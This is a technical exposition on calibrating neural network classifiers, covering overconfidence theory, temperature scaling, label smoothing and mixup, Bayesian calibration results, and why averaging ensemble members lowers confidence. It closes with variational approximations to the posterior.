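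*Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (Xie, Tang and colleagues, 2026) still finds the effect in two image classifiers and a language model, Llama3-8B, fine-tuned to answer multiple-choice science questions. In all three, ECE reached its minimum early and then rose, while accuracy improved only marginally. A 50-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 reached its minimum ECE at epoch 60 of 200 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). Examples on which the network was unsure at that point later gained almost as much confidence as the easy ones. ECE was higher at epoch 40 than at epoch 60 or 200, so stopping even earlier would not have helped. The fully fine-tuned Llama3-8B answered 81.3% of the hardest question set correctly and had an ECE of 0.172. If it was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 98.5%.

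### Overconfidence when the model is correct

Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) prove in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* that logistic regression can be overconfident even when it is too small to memorize its training data. Logistic regression amounts to a two-label network with no hidden layers. Its probability for label 1 is $\sigma(w^\top x)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ and $w$ is a vector of $d$ parameters.

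The theorem assumes that the inputs follow a standard normal distribution and that the labels really do come from a logistic model with some true vector $w^*$. The fitted vector $\hat w$ minimizes the cross-entropy on $n$ examples, with no weight decay or other penalty. Both $d$ and $n$ grow without limit while their ratio settles at a small constant. Then, for every predicted probability $p$ between 0.5 and 1,

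$$p - \Pr\left[\,y = 1 \mid \sigma(\hat w^\top x) = p\,\right] \;\approx\; C_p\,\frac{d}{n}, \qquad C_p > 0$$

The classifier is therefore overconfident at every level of confidence, even with many more examples than parameters. Ten times as many examples per parameter would cut the gap between confidence and accuracy to about a tenth, but the classifier would still be overconfident.

The proof shows where the gap comes from. The fitted vector has a different length from $w^*$ and points in a slightly different direction, at an angle $\theta$. Among inputs with a fitted logit of $s$, the true logit follows a normal distribution with

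$$\text{mean} = \frac{\lVert w^*\rVert \cos\theta}{\lVert\hat w\rVert}\, s, \qquad \text{standard deviation} = \lVert w^*\rVert \sin\theta$$

Bai and colleagues show that the factor multiplying $s$ is below 1 when $d/n$ is small, so the true logit is on average closer to zero than the fitted one. The spread lowers accuracy further because $\sigma$ flattens out at high values, so a logit above the mean raises the probability less than one equally far below the mean lowers it. For example, a fitted logit of 2 gives a confidence of 0.881, but if the factor is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.4, the classifier is right only about 82% of the time.

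This result supports the Bayesian explanation, since the model is well specified and the overconfidence comes entirely from treating an uncertain estimate of $w^*$ as exact. In the classical theory, where $d$ stays fixed while $n$ grows, the model is about equally likely to be overconfident or underconfident at a given confidence level. Systematic overconfidence appears when $d$ grows along with $n$, which Bai and colleagues argue is more realistic.

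They also tested the result outside its assumptions. In simulations with 100 parameters, the classifier was overconfident with 4 to 100 examples per parameter. They then fitted a five-class version to 25,000 CIFAR-10 images with 3,072 features each, and it was also overconfident. To rule out a misspecified model as the cause, they replaced the true labels with random draws from the fitted classifier and trained again, and the overconfidence increased.

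The theorem does not cover networks with hidden layers. Bai and colleagues note that penalizing the length of $\hat w$ will generally reduce the error. They also construct a substitute for $\sigma$ that produces underconfidence, but in their simulation it did so only for confidences between 0.50 and 0.51.

### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling corrects a trained network's confidence with a single positive number, the temperature $T$:

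$$p_T(y = k \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 lowers confidence, and one below 1 raises it. At very high temperatures every label's probability approaches $1/K$. The procedure is as follows:

1. Train the network as usual and then freeze its parameters.
2. Run it on held-out labelled examples and save the logits.
3. Find the $T$ that gives the lowest average log loss on these examples.
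4. Divide the logits of every new input by $T$ before applying softmax.

With two labels and logits of 4 and 0, the confidence is 0.982. Dividing the logits by $T = 2$ gives 2 and 0, which lowers the confidence to 0.881. The predicted label stays the same for any positive $T$ and any number of labels, so temperature scaling cannot change accuracy.

Suppose the network produces these logits, in one order or the other, on 1,000 held-out examples and classifies 881 correctly. The average log loss is 0.494 at $T = 1$, 0.365 at $T = 2$ and 0.432 at $T = 4$. The loss is lowest at $T = 2$, where confidence equals accuracy.

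In practice the gap between the logits varies from one example to the next, and a single number cannot correct every level of confidence separately. Let $g_i$ be the original gap for example $i$, $r_i$ the confidence after scaling, and $c_i$ equal to 1 if the decision is right and 0 if it is wrong. With two labels, setting the derivative of the log loss to zero gives

$$\sum_i g_i\,(r_i - c_i) = 0$$

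Confidence then matches accuracy in a weighted average, where examples with large gaps count most. Errors can still cancel in this average, so the corrected network needs its own reliability diagram.

These are some of Guo and colleagues' results, with ECE computed from 15 groups:

| Data | Network | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet, 110 layers | 0.165 | 0.013 |
| CIFAR-100 | LeNet, 5 layers | 0.049 | 0.020 |
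| CIFAR-10 | ResNet, 110 layers | 0.046 | 0.008 |
| ImageNet | DenseNet, 161 layers | 0.063 | 0.020 |
| 20 Newsgroups (text) | Averaging network | 0.080 | 0.041 |
| Reuters (text) | Averaging network | 0.009 | 0.009 |

More flexible corrections often did worse. Matrix scaling, which applies a full linear transformation to the logits, has about 10,000 parameters when there are 100 classes. It overfitted the 5,000 held-out CIFAR-100 images and raised the 110-layer ResNet's ECE to 0.255. A version with a separate multiplier for each class learned nearly equal multipliers, which suggests that most of the miscalibration came from the overall scale of the logits.

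Fitting $T$ takes a fraction of a second. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) still describes the method as standard and highly effective. It also cites evidence that choosing $T$ to minimize ECE directly gives better calibration than minimizing log loss, although $T$ then depends on the choice of groups.

### Newer architectures

By 2021 the link between high accuracy and poor calibration had weakened. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) measured the calibration of 180 image classifiers from 16 families. The Vision Transformer (ViT), which processes an image as a sequence of patches, and MLP-Mixer were among the best calibrated and were also highly accurate. Neither uses convolutions, the sliding filters in ResNets. Most networks were still slightly overconfident on ImageNet, but the newest designs remained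 better calibrated than older ones after temperature scaling, so a better overall confidence scale did not fully explain their advantage.

Larger networks within a family still tended to have higher ECE. Going from a small ViT to a large one cut the error rate from 19.4% to 11.8% and raised ECE from 0.010 to 0.017. Differences this small can depend on how ECE is computed. For one family of ResNets, Minderer and colleagues found that ECE after scaling rose or fell with accuracy depending on the number of groups. The differences also mattered little for decisions. In a simulation where a user could reject uncertain predictions for a fixed penalty, the more accurate network of a family had a lower total penalty than the better calibrated one at rejection rates up to 70%.

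Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found the opposite error in three newer pre-trained networks. ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA were all underconfident on ImageNet. ConvNeXt was right on 86.2% of images with an ECE of 0.094, which puts its average confidence near 0.77 if it was underconfident at every confidence level. An older ViT was less accurate, at 81.8%, but had an ECE of only 0.038. Hekler and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between accuracy and calibration. Temperature scaling removes the trade-off, lowering ECE to 0.016 for ConvNeXt and 0.021 for ViT.

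Underconfidence also raises the clinic's costs. At the clinic's prices, a review is worth its cost only when confidence is below 0.9. If a network reports 0.85 confidence on images it gets right 95% of the time, the clinic pays 1 unit to review each one, although skipping the review would cost 0.5 units on average. An ensemble that lowered confidence further would make this worse.

Several medical classifiers also turned out to be underconfident, as the temperatures fitted to them show:

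- *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction* (2026) reports an average temperature of 0.62 for a ViT and a ResNet that classify brain scans. Scaling reduced their ECEs from about 0.066 and 0.072 to 0.020 and 0.016.
- *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) gives temperatures between 0.75 and 0.82 for two chest X-ray networks, fitted on data from the same source as the training data.
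- In *Reliability-Aware Ensemble Classification Under Class Imbalance* (2026), a study of cervical cell images, two transformers had temperatures of about 0.25. That was the lowest value the search allowed, so the best value may have been lower still.

But networks are not reliably underconfident on medical images. When Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned networks on four biomedical data sets, the ImageNet pattern disappeared, and networks with lower error rates generally had lower ECE. Overconfidence also persists elsewhere. With ordinary training, Xie and colleagues' 50-layer ResNet had an ECE of 0.092 on CIFAR-100. In *Calibrated and uncertain?*, Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025) describe the published evidence on calibration as conflicting. They found all six methods they tried well calibrated on artificial two-class data with two features, including two methods that used only one trained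 network. A single network can therefore be well calibrated on a simple enough problem.

For networks that compare images with text, calibration depends heavily on how one turns similarities into logits. CLIP scores an image against each class name with a similarity between −1 and 1. If softmax used these raw scores with 1,000 classes, confidence could never exceed 0.008, even if one class scored 1 and all the others scored −1. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) describes the raw probabilities as nearly uniform and rescales them with a temperature. Minderer and colleagues, by contrast, found CLIP well calibrated for its accuracy.

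### Training choices that change confidence

Label smoothing lowers confidence by changing the training targets. It takes a small share $\varepsilon$ of the probability from the true label and spreads it evenly over all $K$ labels, so the true label's target is $1 - \varepsilon + \varepsilon/K$. With two labels and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the target is 0.95, and the training loss is lowest at a logit gap of 2.94. A wider gap raises the loss, so training stops pushing confidence higher. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) likewise analyses the method as a penalty on differences between logits. But the target doesn't depend on the network's accuracy on new data. A network that is 95% confident on new data is overconfident if it is right 80% of the time and underconfident if it is right 99% of the time.

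Research on label smoothing and calibration goes back to *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (2019). Minderer and colleagues later trained networks with different amounts of smoothing. Some smoothing gave the lowest ECE before temperature scaling, but training without smoothing was best afterwards. They recommend training without it and fitting a temperature instead. EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, the only family in their comparison trained with label smoothing, was also the only strongly underconfident one. *Last-layer committee machines for uncertainty estimations of benthic imagery* (2025) reports that smoothing often raised ECE on seabed photographs until temperature scaling corrected it.

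Mixup trains the network on blends of two examples. An image that is 70% cat and 30% dog gets the label probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, so the network learns to give less extreme predictions. *On Mixup Training* (2019) reported better calibration, but *On Calibration of Mixup Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) stated that mixup does not guarantee it. A setting called $\alpha$ controls how often the blends are close to even, and *Deep Neural Network Calibration by Reducing Classifier Shift with Stochastic Masking* (2025) reports that large values tend to make networks underconfident.

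In Xie and colleagues' results, the effect of label smoothing and mixup on calibration depended on the dataset. On CIFAR-100, label smoothing lowered ECE from 0.092 to 0.040 and mixup lowered it to 0.054. On CIFAR-10, mixup halved ECE from 0.034 to 0.017, while label smoothing raised it slightly to 0.037.

The effect of pre-training is less clear. Minderer and colleagues pre-trained the same ResNet design on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images, and its ECE after temperature scaling stayed between 0.018 and 0.019. Longer pre-training made networks more accurate but slightly worse calibrated. Hekler and colleagues list large-scale pre-training, architecture, data augmentation and regularization as possible causes of the underconfidence they found, but they did not test these separately. The fitted temperature is therefore a better indicator of whether a network is overconfident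 or underconfident than its age or size.

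## Why averaging over many networks changes confidence

The rules of probability guarantee that exact Bayesian predictions are calibrated, but only if the prior and likelihood are correct. Whatever its prior, an ensemble is less confident than its members are on average whenever they disagree about the label. This helps if the members are overconfident, but it can make an ensemble of calibrated members underconfident.

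### Calibration under exact Bayes

Suppose the true parameters are a random draw from the prior $p(\theta)$, and both the training labels and the label $y$ of a new input $x$ follow the likelihood. Once $\theta$ is known, the training data $D$ add no further information about $y$. If the new input by itself also reveals nothing about $\theta$, the law of total probability gives

$$\Pr[\,y = k \mid x, D\,] = \int p(k \mid x, \theta)\, p(\theta \mid D)\, d\theta = p(k \mid x, D)$$

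For the chosen label $\hat y(x)$, this probability is the confidence $r(x)$. Averaging over all cases with confidence $r$ gives

$$\Pr[\,y = \hat y(x) \mid r(x) = r\,] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\Pr[\,y = \hat y(x) \mid x, D\,] \,\big|\, r(x) = r\bigr] = \mathbb{E}[\,r(x) \mid r(x) = r\,] = r$$

which is the definition of perfect calibration. The same steps work within any group of cases selected using only $x$ and $D$, such as all the images that the classifier labels malignant.

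*Approximate posterior recalibration* (2026) lists three possible sources of error: the prior, the model of the data, and the computation. Developers can test the computation separately by simulating parameters from the prior and labels from the likelihood, which makes the prior and the model of the data correct by construction. The guide to Stan, a program for Bayesian statistics, applies this argument to intervals on its page *bayes is calibrated by construction*. On such simulated data, a 90% posterior interval should contain the true parameter 90% of the time.

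### Three labels per cell

Suppose the inputs fall into many cells, and the training data contain three labels per cell, each benign or malignant. Each cell has its own malignancy rate, drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, and the labels in one cell carry no information about another.

Maximum likelihood, the objective of ordinary training, sets each cell's probability of malignancy to the share of its three labels that are malignant. The Bayesian prediction with a uniform prior averages over all possible rates, weighted by the posterior. If $s$ of $n$ labels are malignant, this average is $(s+1)/(n+2)$, so three malignant labels give 4/5 and two give 3/5. Both methods choose the majority label, so they have the same accuracy.

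| Training labels | Share of cells | Maximum likelihood confidence | Bayesian confidence | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Two against one | 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The calibration error is 0.5 × 0.200 + 0.5 × 0.067 = 0.133 for maximum likelihood and zero for Bayes.

The Bayesian confidences are right on average over the cells but not within each cell. In a cell with a rate of 0.5, the three labels agree a quarter of the time, and the Bayesian confidence is then 0.80 for a label that is right half the time. In a cell with a rate of 0.95, three malignant labels also give a confidence of 0.80, which is 0.15 too low. These errors cancel across cells because the rates really are spread uniformly.

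A network is usually trained and tested on data from one fixed true function, and a large test set averages over inputs, not over the other functions that the prior allowed. The cancellation then works only to the extent that different inputs depend on different parameters, as the cells do. *Calibrating Bayesian Inference* (2025) treats a single fixed truth as a case of a wrong prior. On this view, any prior that allows more than one value is misspecified, and some false hypotheses will often get a high posterior probability.

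### A wrong prior or likelihood

Now suppose the true rates follow a Beta(0.1, 0.1) distribution, while the Bayesian model still assumes a uniform one. About three quarters of the cells then have rates below 0.05 or above 0.95, so most cells are almost entirely benign or almost entirely malignant. The predictions stay the same but the truth changes:

| Training labels | Share of cells | Maximum likelihood confidence | Bayesian confidence | True accuracy |
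|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 0.875 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.969 |
| Two against one | 0.125 | 0.667 | 0.60 | 0.656 |

The calibration error is now 0.029 for maximum likelihood and 0.155 for Bayes, so the wrong prior has reversed the result. Bayes is underconfident because its prior gives weight to ambiguous cells, which are very rare.

The Bayesian predictions still have the better log loss, at 0.314. In cells where all three training labels agree, maximum likelihood gives zero probability to labels that occur about 3% of the time, so its log loss is infinite.

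A wrong prior can do less damage than this. If the true rates follow Beta($a$, $a$), the uniform prior gives better-calibrated confidence than maximum likelihood in both rows of the table whenever $a$ is above 0.375. At $a = 10$, where the rates cluster around one half, both methods are overconfident, with calibration errors of 0.123 for Bayes and 0.228 for maximum likelihood. Maximum likelihood does better only if the true labels are much more clear-cut than the prior assumes.

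The training data can also reveal the problem. Under a uniform prior, all three labels should agree in half the cells, but under Beta(0.1, 0.1) they agree in 87.5%. Anyone who compared these figures would have good reason to change the prior.

More labels per cell reduce the effect of the prior. With 30 labels that all agree, the Bayesian confidence is 0.969 and the true accuracy is 0.997, so the gap shrinks to 0.028, from 0.169 with three labels. Adding more cells with three labels each would not shrink the gap, because every new cell adds a new unknown rate. A network with more parameters than training examples may be closer to the three-label case than to the 30-label one.

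*Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2026), a review, considers a wrong likelihood more troublesome than a wrong prior in models with a fixed number of parameters, because the prior's influence fades as data accumulate. Suppose the rates in the cells are uniform, as assumed, but the three training labels in each cell come from three photographs of the same lesion. The likelihood treats the labels as independent, so Bayesian confidence is 0.80. But the cell contains only one diagnosis, so the true accuracy is 0.667. With 30 photographs of the lesion, the overconfidence is worse, because confidence rises to 0.969 while accuracy stays at 0.667.

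### Dawid's theorem on coherent forecasters

Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, proved a related result about a forecaster who predicts a sequence of events, such as whether it will rain each day. The forecaster is coherent, meaning that his probabilities obey the laws of probability, and he learns each outcome before making the next forecast.

Select a set of days by any rule that uses only information available before the outcome, for example all days with a forecast close to 30%. After $k$ days, let $p_k$ be the fraction of the selected days on which it rained and $\pi_k$ the average forecast for them. If the rule keeps selecting days for ever, then

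$$p_k - \pi_k \to 0$$

with probability one under the forecaster's own distribution.

The proof uses the fact that, given the past, the expected difference between an outcome and its forecast is zero. Consider the sum of these differences, with the difference on the $j$-th selected day divided by $j$. Each outcome has a variance of at most 1/4, so the variance of the sum never exceeds $\frac{1}{4}\left(1 + \frac{1}{2^2} + \frac{1}{3^2} + \dots\right) = \pi^2/24$. The sum therefore converges, which implies that the average difference tends to zero.

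Dawid's theorem describes what the forecaster expects, which may not happen. Joseph Kadane pointed out in a published comment that a forecaster can be coherent while being certain of rain on every odd-numbered day and certain of no rain on every even-numbered day. Oakes (1985) showed that for any forecasting rule, one can construct a process that makes it miscalibrated. In his construction, it rains on only 20% of the days with a forecast of 80%. According to Dawid, the forecasts will actually be calibrated in the long run, under mild technical assumptions, if the model includes the true process and the prior doesn't rule it out.

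With a uniform prior on a constant rain rate, the forecast after $s$ wet days out of $n$ is $(s+1)/(n+2)$, the same formula as for the cells, and it approaches the true rate as outcomes arrive. A classifier with frozen parameters gets no such feedback, so in a cell where all three labels agreed, its confidence stays at 0.80 however many cases it sees, even if the true rate is 0.5. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A subjectivist view of calibration*, concluded that a coherent Bayesian who receives feedback always expects to be calibrated, but one who doesn't expects this only under certain conditions.

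Dawid thought his theorem had "destructive implications" for the theory of coherence. A coherent forecaster must give zero probability to being miscalibrated in the long run, however strong the evidence that he is, and he becomes incoherent if he corrects his forecasts to fit that evidence. Dawid saw no such difficulty for a constructed system, such as a program for medical diagnosis, because people use it tentatively and modify or discard it once it conflicts with reality. This reasoning supports testing a Bayesian ensemble on held-out data and correcting its confidence if necessary.

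### How disagreement lowers confidence

Take an ensemble of $M$ members with weights $w_1, \dots, w_M$ that add up to one. Its confidence satisfies

$$\max_k \sum_{m=1}^{M} w_m\, p(k \mid x, \theta_m) \;\le\; \sum_{m=1}^{M} w_m \max_k\, p(k \mid x, \theta_m)$$

An ensemble's confidence is at most the weighted average of its members' confidences, because no member can give the ensemble's chosen label a higher probability than it gives its own top label. Mathematically, this holds because the maximum is a convex function. The two values are equal only if some label is top for every member with a positive weight.

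Suppose an ensemble has three equally weighted networks that assign probabilities of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.30 to label A, and the only other label is B. The third network predicts B with a confidence of 0.70, so the networks' average confidence is (0.99 + 0.95 + 0.70)/3 = 0.88. The ensemble predicts A with a confidence of (0.99 + 0.95 + 0.30)/3 = 0.747. This is 0.133 lower only because the third network predicts a different label. If it had assigned A a probability of 0.70, the ensemble's confidence would also have been 0.88.

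This calculation does not use the true label. The ensemble is almost perfectly calibrated if A is right 75% of the time in such cases, but badly underconfident if A is right 95% of the time.

Averaging also changes decisions, and usually makes them more accurate. Define overconfidence here as average confidence minus accuracy over a test set. Then

$$\text{ensemble overconfidence} = \text{average member overconfidence} - \text{fall in confidence} - \text{gain in accuracy}$$

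The fall in confidence is never negative. If accuracy rises too, both changes push the ensemble towards underconfidence.

This also explains how exact Bayesian averaging can still be calibrated. In the three-label example with the correct uniform prior, suppose a single classifier uses one rate drawn from each cell's posterior. Over all cells, this classifier has an average confidence of 0.75 but is right only 65% of the time. The average over the whole posterior has a confidence of 0.70 and is right 70% of the time. Averaging lowers confidence by 0.05 and raises accuracy by 0.05, which exactly removes the single classifier's overconfidence of 0.10.

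Averaging the predictions of networks drawn from a correct posterior removes exactly the amount by which the individual networks are overconfident. Ordinary training does not ensure this for a set of trained networks. The amount that averaging removes also depends on how much the networks disagree, so it changes if the builder uses a cold posterior, which is narrower than the one Bayes' rule gives.

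### Averaging compared with the best single fit

The inequality compares an ensemble with its own members, but a user may want to compare it with one network at the peak of the posterior. Sadatsafavi and Riley (2026), in *Progression to the mean*, studied this comparison for logistic regression. Suppose the posterior for one patient's logit is normal with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\tau$. The single model's probability is $\sigma(\mu)$, with the same $\sigma$ as in Bai and colleagues' theorem. An approximation due to MacKay gives the average as

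$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma(z)] \;\approx\; \sigma\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{1 + \pi\tau^2/8}}\right)$$

The average is closer to 0.5 because $\sigma$ flattens at high values. For $\mu = 2$, the single model's confidence is 0.881, while the average is about 0.845 if $\tau = 1$ and 0.777 if $\tau = 2$. This happens under a flat prior too, and even if every plausible model predicts the same label.

The formula has the same form as temperature scaling, with a temperature of $\sqrt{1 + \pi\tau^2/8}$, or 1.18 and 1.60 in the two examples. But this temperature varies with the input and is highest where the data leave the logit most uncertain. This is averaging's main theoretical advantage over a simple correction, provided the posterior's $\tau$ is realistic.

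Sadatsafavi and Riley tested the effect of averaging on records of 40,830 heart-attack patients, 7% of whom died within 30 days. They repeatedly trained models on 250, 500 or 1,000 patients and tested them on the rest. Averaging improved the calibration slope, which shows whether predictions are too extreme, but moved the ratio of observed to predicted deaths away from 1. With a flat prior, the single model's predictions add up to exactly the number of deaths in its training data. Averaging pulls probabilities towards 0.5, which raises most of them because most patients have a low risk.

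Decisions still improved overall. With a flat prior and treatment for anyone with a risk of at least 2%, a single model would have needed about 520 training patients to match the clinical benefit of an averaged model trained on 250, and about 1,390 to match one trained on 1,000. The relative advantage of averaging shrank as the data grew and the posterior narrowed.

### Why calibrated members can make an underconfident ensemble

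It may seem that averaging well-calibrated networks should give a well-calibrated ensemble. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, give a small counterexample. Two classifiers each give a label a probability of either 0.25 or 0.75, and the four combinations are equally common:

| First classifier | Second classifier | Average | True probability |
|---|---|---|---|
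| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 |

Each classifier is perfectly calibrated on its own. When the first gives 0.75, for example, the true probability is 0.50 half the time and 1 half the time, which averages to 0.75. The average of the two classifiers is correct when they disagree but too cautious when they agree, because averaging does not count their agreement as extra evidence.

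Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, proved that this always happens to some degree: any weighted average of distinct calibrated forecasts, with more than one positive weight, is uncalibrated. A short argument shows why. Let $p_m$ be member $m$'s probability for a given label, let $\bar p$ be the weighted average, and let $Y$ be 1 if the label is correct and 0 if not. Calibration of each member implies $\mathbb{E}[Y p_m] = \mathbb{E}[p_m^2]$, so

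$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(Y - \bar p)\,\bar p\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\,\sum_m w_m\, p_m^2 - \bar p^{\,2}\Bigr]$$

The right side is the average variance of the members' probabilities, which is positive if they ever differ. The left side would be zero if $\bar p$ were calibrated. Since it is positive, the label tends to be correct more often than $\bar p$ implies when $\bar p$ is high and less often when it is low, so the average is not extreme enough.

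Averaging can improve calibration when the individual forecasts are overconfident, as Stephen Hora showed in 2004 work cited in the review *Forecast combinations* (2022). Rahaman and Thiery (2021) reached the same conclusion for neural networks in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*.

### Should the members be calibrated?

*Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* (Wu and Gales, 2021) applies the convexity inequality to confidence. An ensemble's average confidence can't exceed the average confidence of its members. If each member is calibrated, meaning its average confidence equals its accuracy, then the ensemble's confidence can't exceed the members' average accuracy. A calibrated ensemble of such members therefore can't be more accurate than they are on average, and an ensemble that is more accurate must be underconfident.

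For example, if the members' average confidence and accuracy are both 76% and the ensemble is right 81% of the time, the ensemble's average confidence is still at most 76%, so it is underconfident by at least 5 percentage points. Perfect calibration requires average confidence to equal accuracy, though that alone is not enough.

Wu and Gales tested this with ensembles of ten networks. These are their results before any temperature scaling:

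| Data | Network | Accuracy, single | Accuracy, ensemble | ECE, single | ECE, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | LeNet | 42.1% | 49.2% | 0.029 | 0.116 |
| CIFAR-100 | DenseNet, 100 layers | 76.0% | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.025 |
| CIFAR-100 | DenseNet, 121 layers | 78.9% | 82.7% | 0.094 | 0.016 |
| CIFAR-100 | Wide ResNet | 80.1% | 83.5% | 0.048 | 0.032 |
| CIFAR-10 | LeNet | 75.3% | 80.1% | 0.021 | 0.092 |

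Averaging greatly improved the calibration of the DenseNets, which had been very overconfident. LeNet was already fairly well calibrated, and averaging roughly quadrupled its ECE. The LeNet ensemble's accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 0.49, and its average confidence was about 0.38 if it was underconfident throughout. More than half of that gap came from the gain in accuracy, and the rest came from lower confidence or from underconfidence the members already had.

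Wu and Gales corrected the ensemble members with temperature scaling before averaging their predictions. On CIFAR-100, the ensembles of LeNets, DenseNets and ResNets were all underconfident. The underconfidence was greater when they combined four ensembles of different designs, including LeNet, with equal weights. Each ensemble had an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 0.02 after correction, but the combination had an ECE of 0.122. LeNet's low confidence lowered the average, while the accuracy of the combination stayed at 83%.

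*Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025), a study of ensembles that forecast the El Niño climate cycle, reports that averaging raised accuracy but kept confidence from rising with it. It notes that the same bias can affect Bayesian ensembles. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) found that averaging two models worsened calibration but made confidence better at separating right decisions from wrong ones. A clinic that refers the cases with the lowest confidence to a doctor could still benefit from such an ensemble, as long as it sets the referral threshold from held-out data rather than treating confidence as the probability of being correct.

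Wu and Gales conclude that builders should calibrate the ensemble's prediction rather than each member separately. The best temperature for the ensemble was consistently lower than the best for its members, because averaging had already reduced confidence. Applying a fitted temperature after averaging cut the LeNet ensemble's ECE on CIFAR-100 from 0.116 to 0.022. For the 100-layer DenseNet, it cut ECE from 0.025 to 0.018. Fitting separate temperatures for six ranges of confidence reduced the DenseNet ensemble's ECE to 0.013.

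*On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) also recommends calibrating the ensemble as a whole, but divides every member's logits by a shared temperature before averaging. This can change the ensemble's decision, even though it never changes any member's. In the three-member example, the average probability of A is 0.747. As the temperature rises, all three members' logits shrink, and the balance between the two confident members and the dissenter shifts. The builder should therefore measure accuracy again after fitting the shared temperature.

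## Approximating the posterior

Averaging removes the right amount of overconfidence only if the networks come from a correct posterior, and nobody can compute that posterior exactly for a network of useful size. Practitioners therefore use approximations. Some methods fit a simple distribution around one trained network, some move through parameter space and keep samples, and deep ensembles train several networks from scratch. The compute needed for training differs by a factor of more than 100,000 across these methods, and those closest to the exact posterior are not always the best calibrated.

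### Why the exact posterior is out of reach

One pass over the training data gives the posterior density of any one parameter vector, up to the constant $p(D)$. Computing $p(D)$ and the averaged prediction is difficult because both require an integral over all parameter vectors. A grid with 10 values for each of 100 parameters would have $10^{100}$ points, and image classifiers have millions of parameters.

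Drawing parameter vectors at random from the prior and weighting them by likelihood doesn't work either. On 50,000 images in ten classes, a network that guesses uniformly has a total loss of about 115,000, and a trained network with an average loss of 0.1 per image has a total loss of 5,000. The trained network's likelihood is higher by a factor of about $e^{110{,}000}$, so random draws would practically never find a vector with a likelihood close to the trained network's.

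The posterior also has a complicated shape. Swapping two hidden units, along with their connections, leaves the network's function unchanged, so a layer of 50 units has $50!$, or about $3 \times 10^{64}$, equivalent arrangements. These copies are harmless because they make the same predictions, but peaks with different predictions matter more. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021) plots the posterior density on a flat slice through three sampled networks and shows three apparently separate peaks. One sampling run had moved between all three, which suggests that they connect through dimensions outside the slice.

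A user needs only the average prediction, which $M$ draws from the posterior can estimate:

$$p(y \mid x, D) \approx \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} p(y \mid x, \theta_m)$$

If a label's probability has a standard deviation of 0.2 across the posterior, its average over 5 independent draws has a standard error of 0.09, and its average over 50 has a standard error of 0.03. More draws reduce that error, but they can't correct for drawing from a distribution that differs from the posterior.

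### Variational inference

Variational inference chooses a simple family of distributions and searches it for the member $q(\theta)$ closest to the posterior. It measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \mathbb{E}_q[\log q(\theta) - \log p(\theta)]$, which is zero only if the two distributions are the same. Substituting Bayes' rule gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\bigl[\mathcal{L}(\theta \mid D)\bigr] + \mathrm{KL}\bigl(q \,\|\, p(\theta)\bigr) = \mathrm{KL}\bigl(q \,\|\, p(\theta \mid D)\bigr) - \log p(D)$$

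The last term does not depend on $q$, so minimizing the left side, which contains only the loss and the prior, brings $q$ as close to the posterior as the family allows. The expected loss favours parameter vectors that fit the data, and the KL term penalizes $q$ for moving away from the prior or becoming much narrower than it.

The usual family is the diagonal Gaussian, which gives each parameter its own mean $m_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$ and treats the parameters as independent. This doubles the number of values to learn. Training then repeats these steps:

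1. Draw a standard normal number $\varepsilon_i$ for each parameter and set $\theta_i = m_i + \sigma_i \varepsilon_i$.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at $\theta$ on a small random batch of training examples, scaled up to the size of the full training set.
3. Use this gradient to update $m_i$, and the gradient times $\varepsilon_i$ to update $\sigma_i$. Add the gradient of the KL term to both.

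Writing $\theta_i$ as $m_i + \sigma_i \varepsilon_i$ is called reparameterization. It puts the randomness in $\varepsilon_i$, which has a fixed distribution, so ordinary backpropagation can compute how the loss changes with $m_i$ and $\sigma_i$. After training, the builder draws $M$ networks from $q$ and averages their predictions.

The independence assumption can leave most of the overconfidence in place. Suppose the exact posterior for two parameters is Gaussian, with standard deviations of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The closest diagonal Gaussian has a variance of $1 - 0.9^2 = 0.19$ for each parameter. If an input's logit is the sum of the two parameters, the logit's variance is 3.8 under the exact posterior but only 0.38 under the approximation. For an average logit of 2, MacKay's formula gives a confidence of 0.780 with the exact variance and 0.866 with the approximate one, compared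 with 0.881 for the single network at the posterior's peak. The approximation can also make the variance too large. For the difference of the two parameters, it gives a variance of 0.38 instead of the exact 0.2.

A Gaussian also has only one peak. The divergence heavily penalizes any $q$ that puts probability where the posterior has almost none, so a Gaussian usually fits one of the posterior's peaks and leaves out the others.

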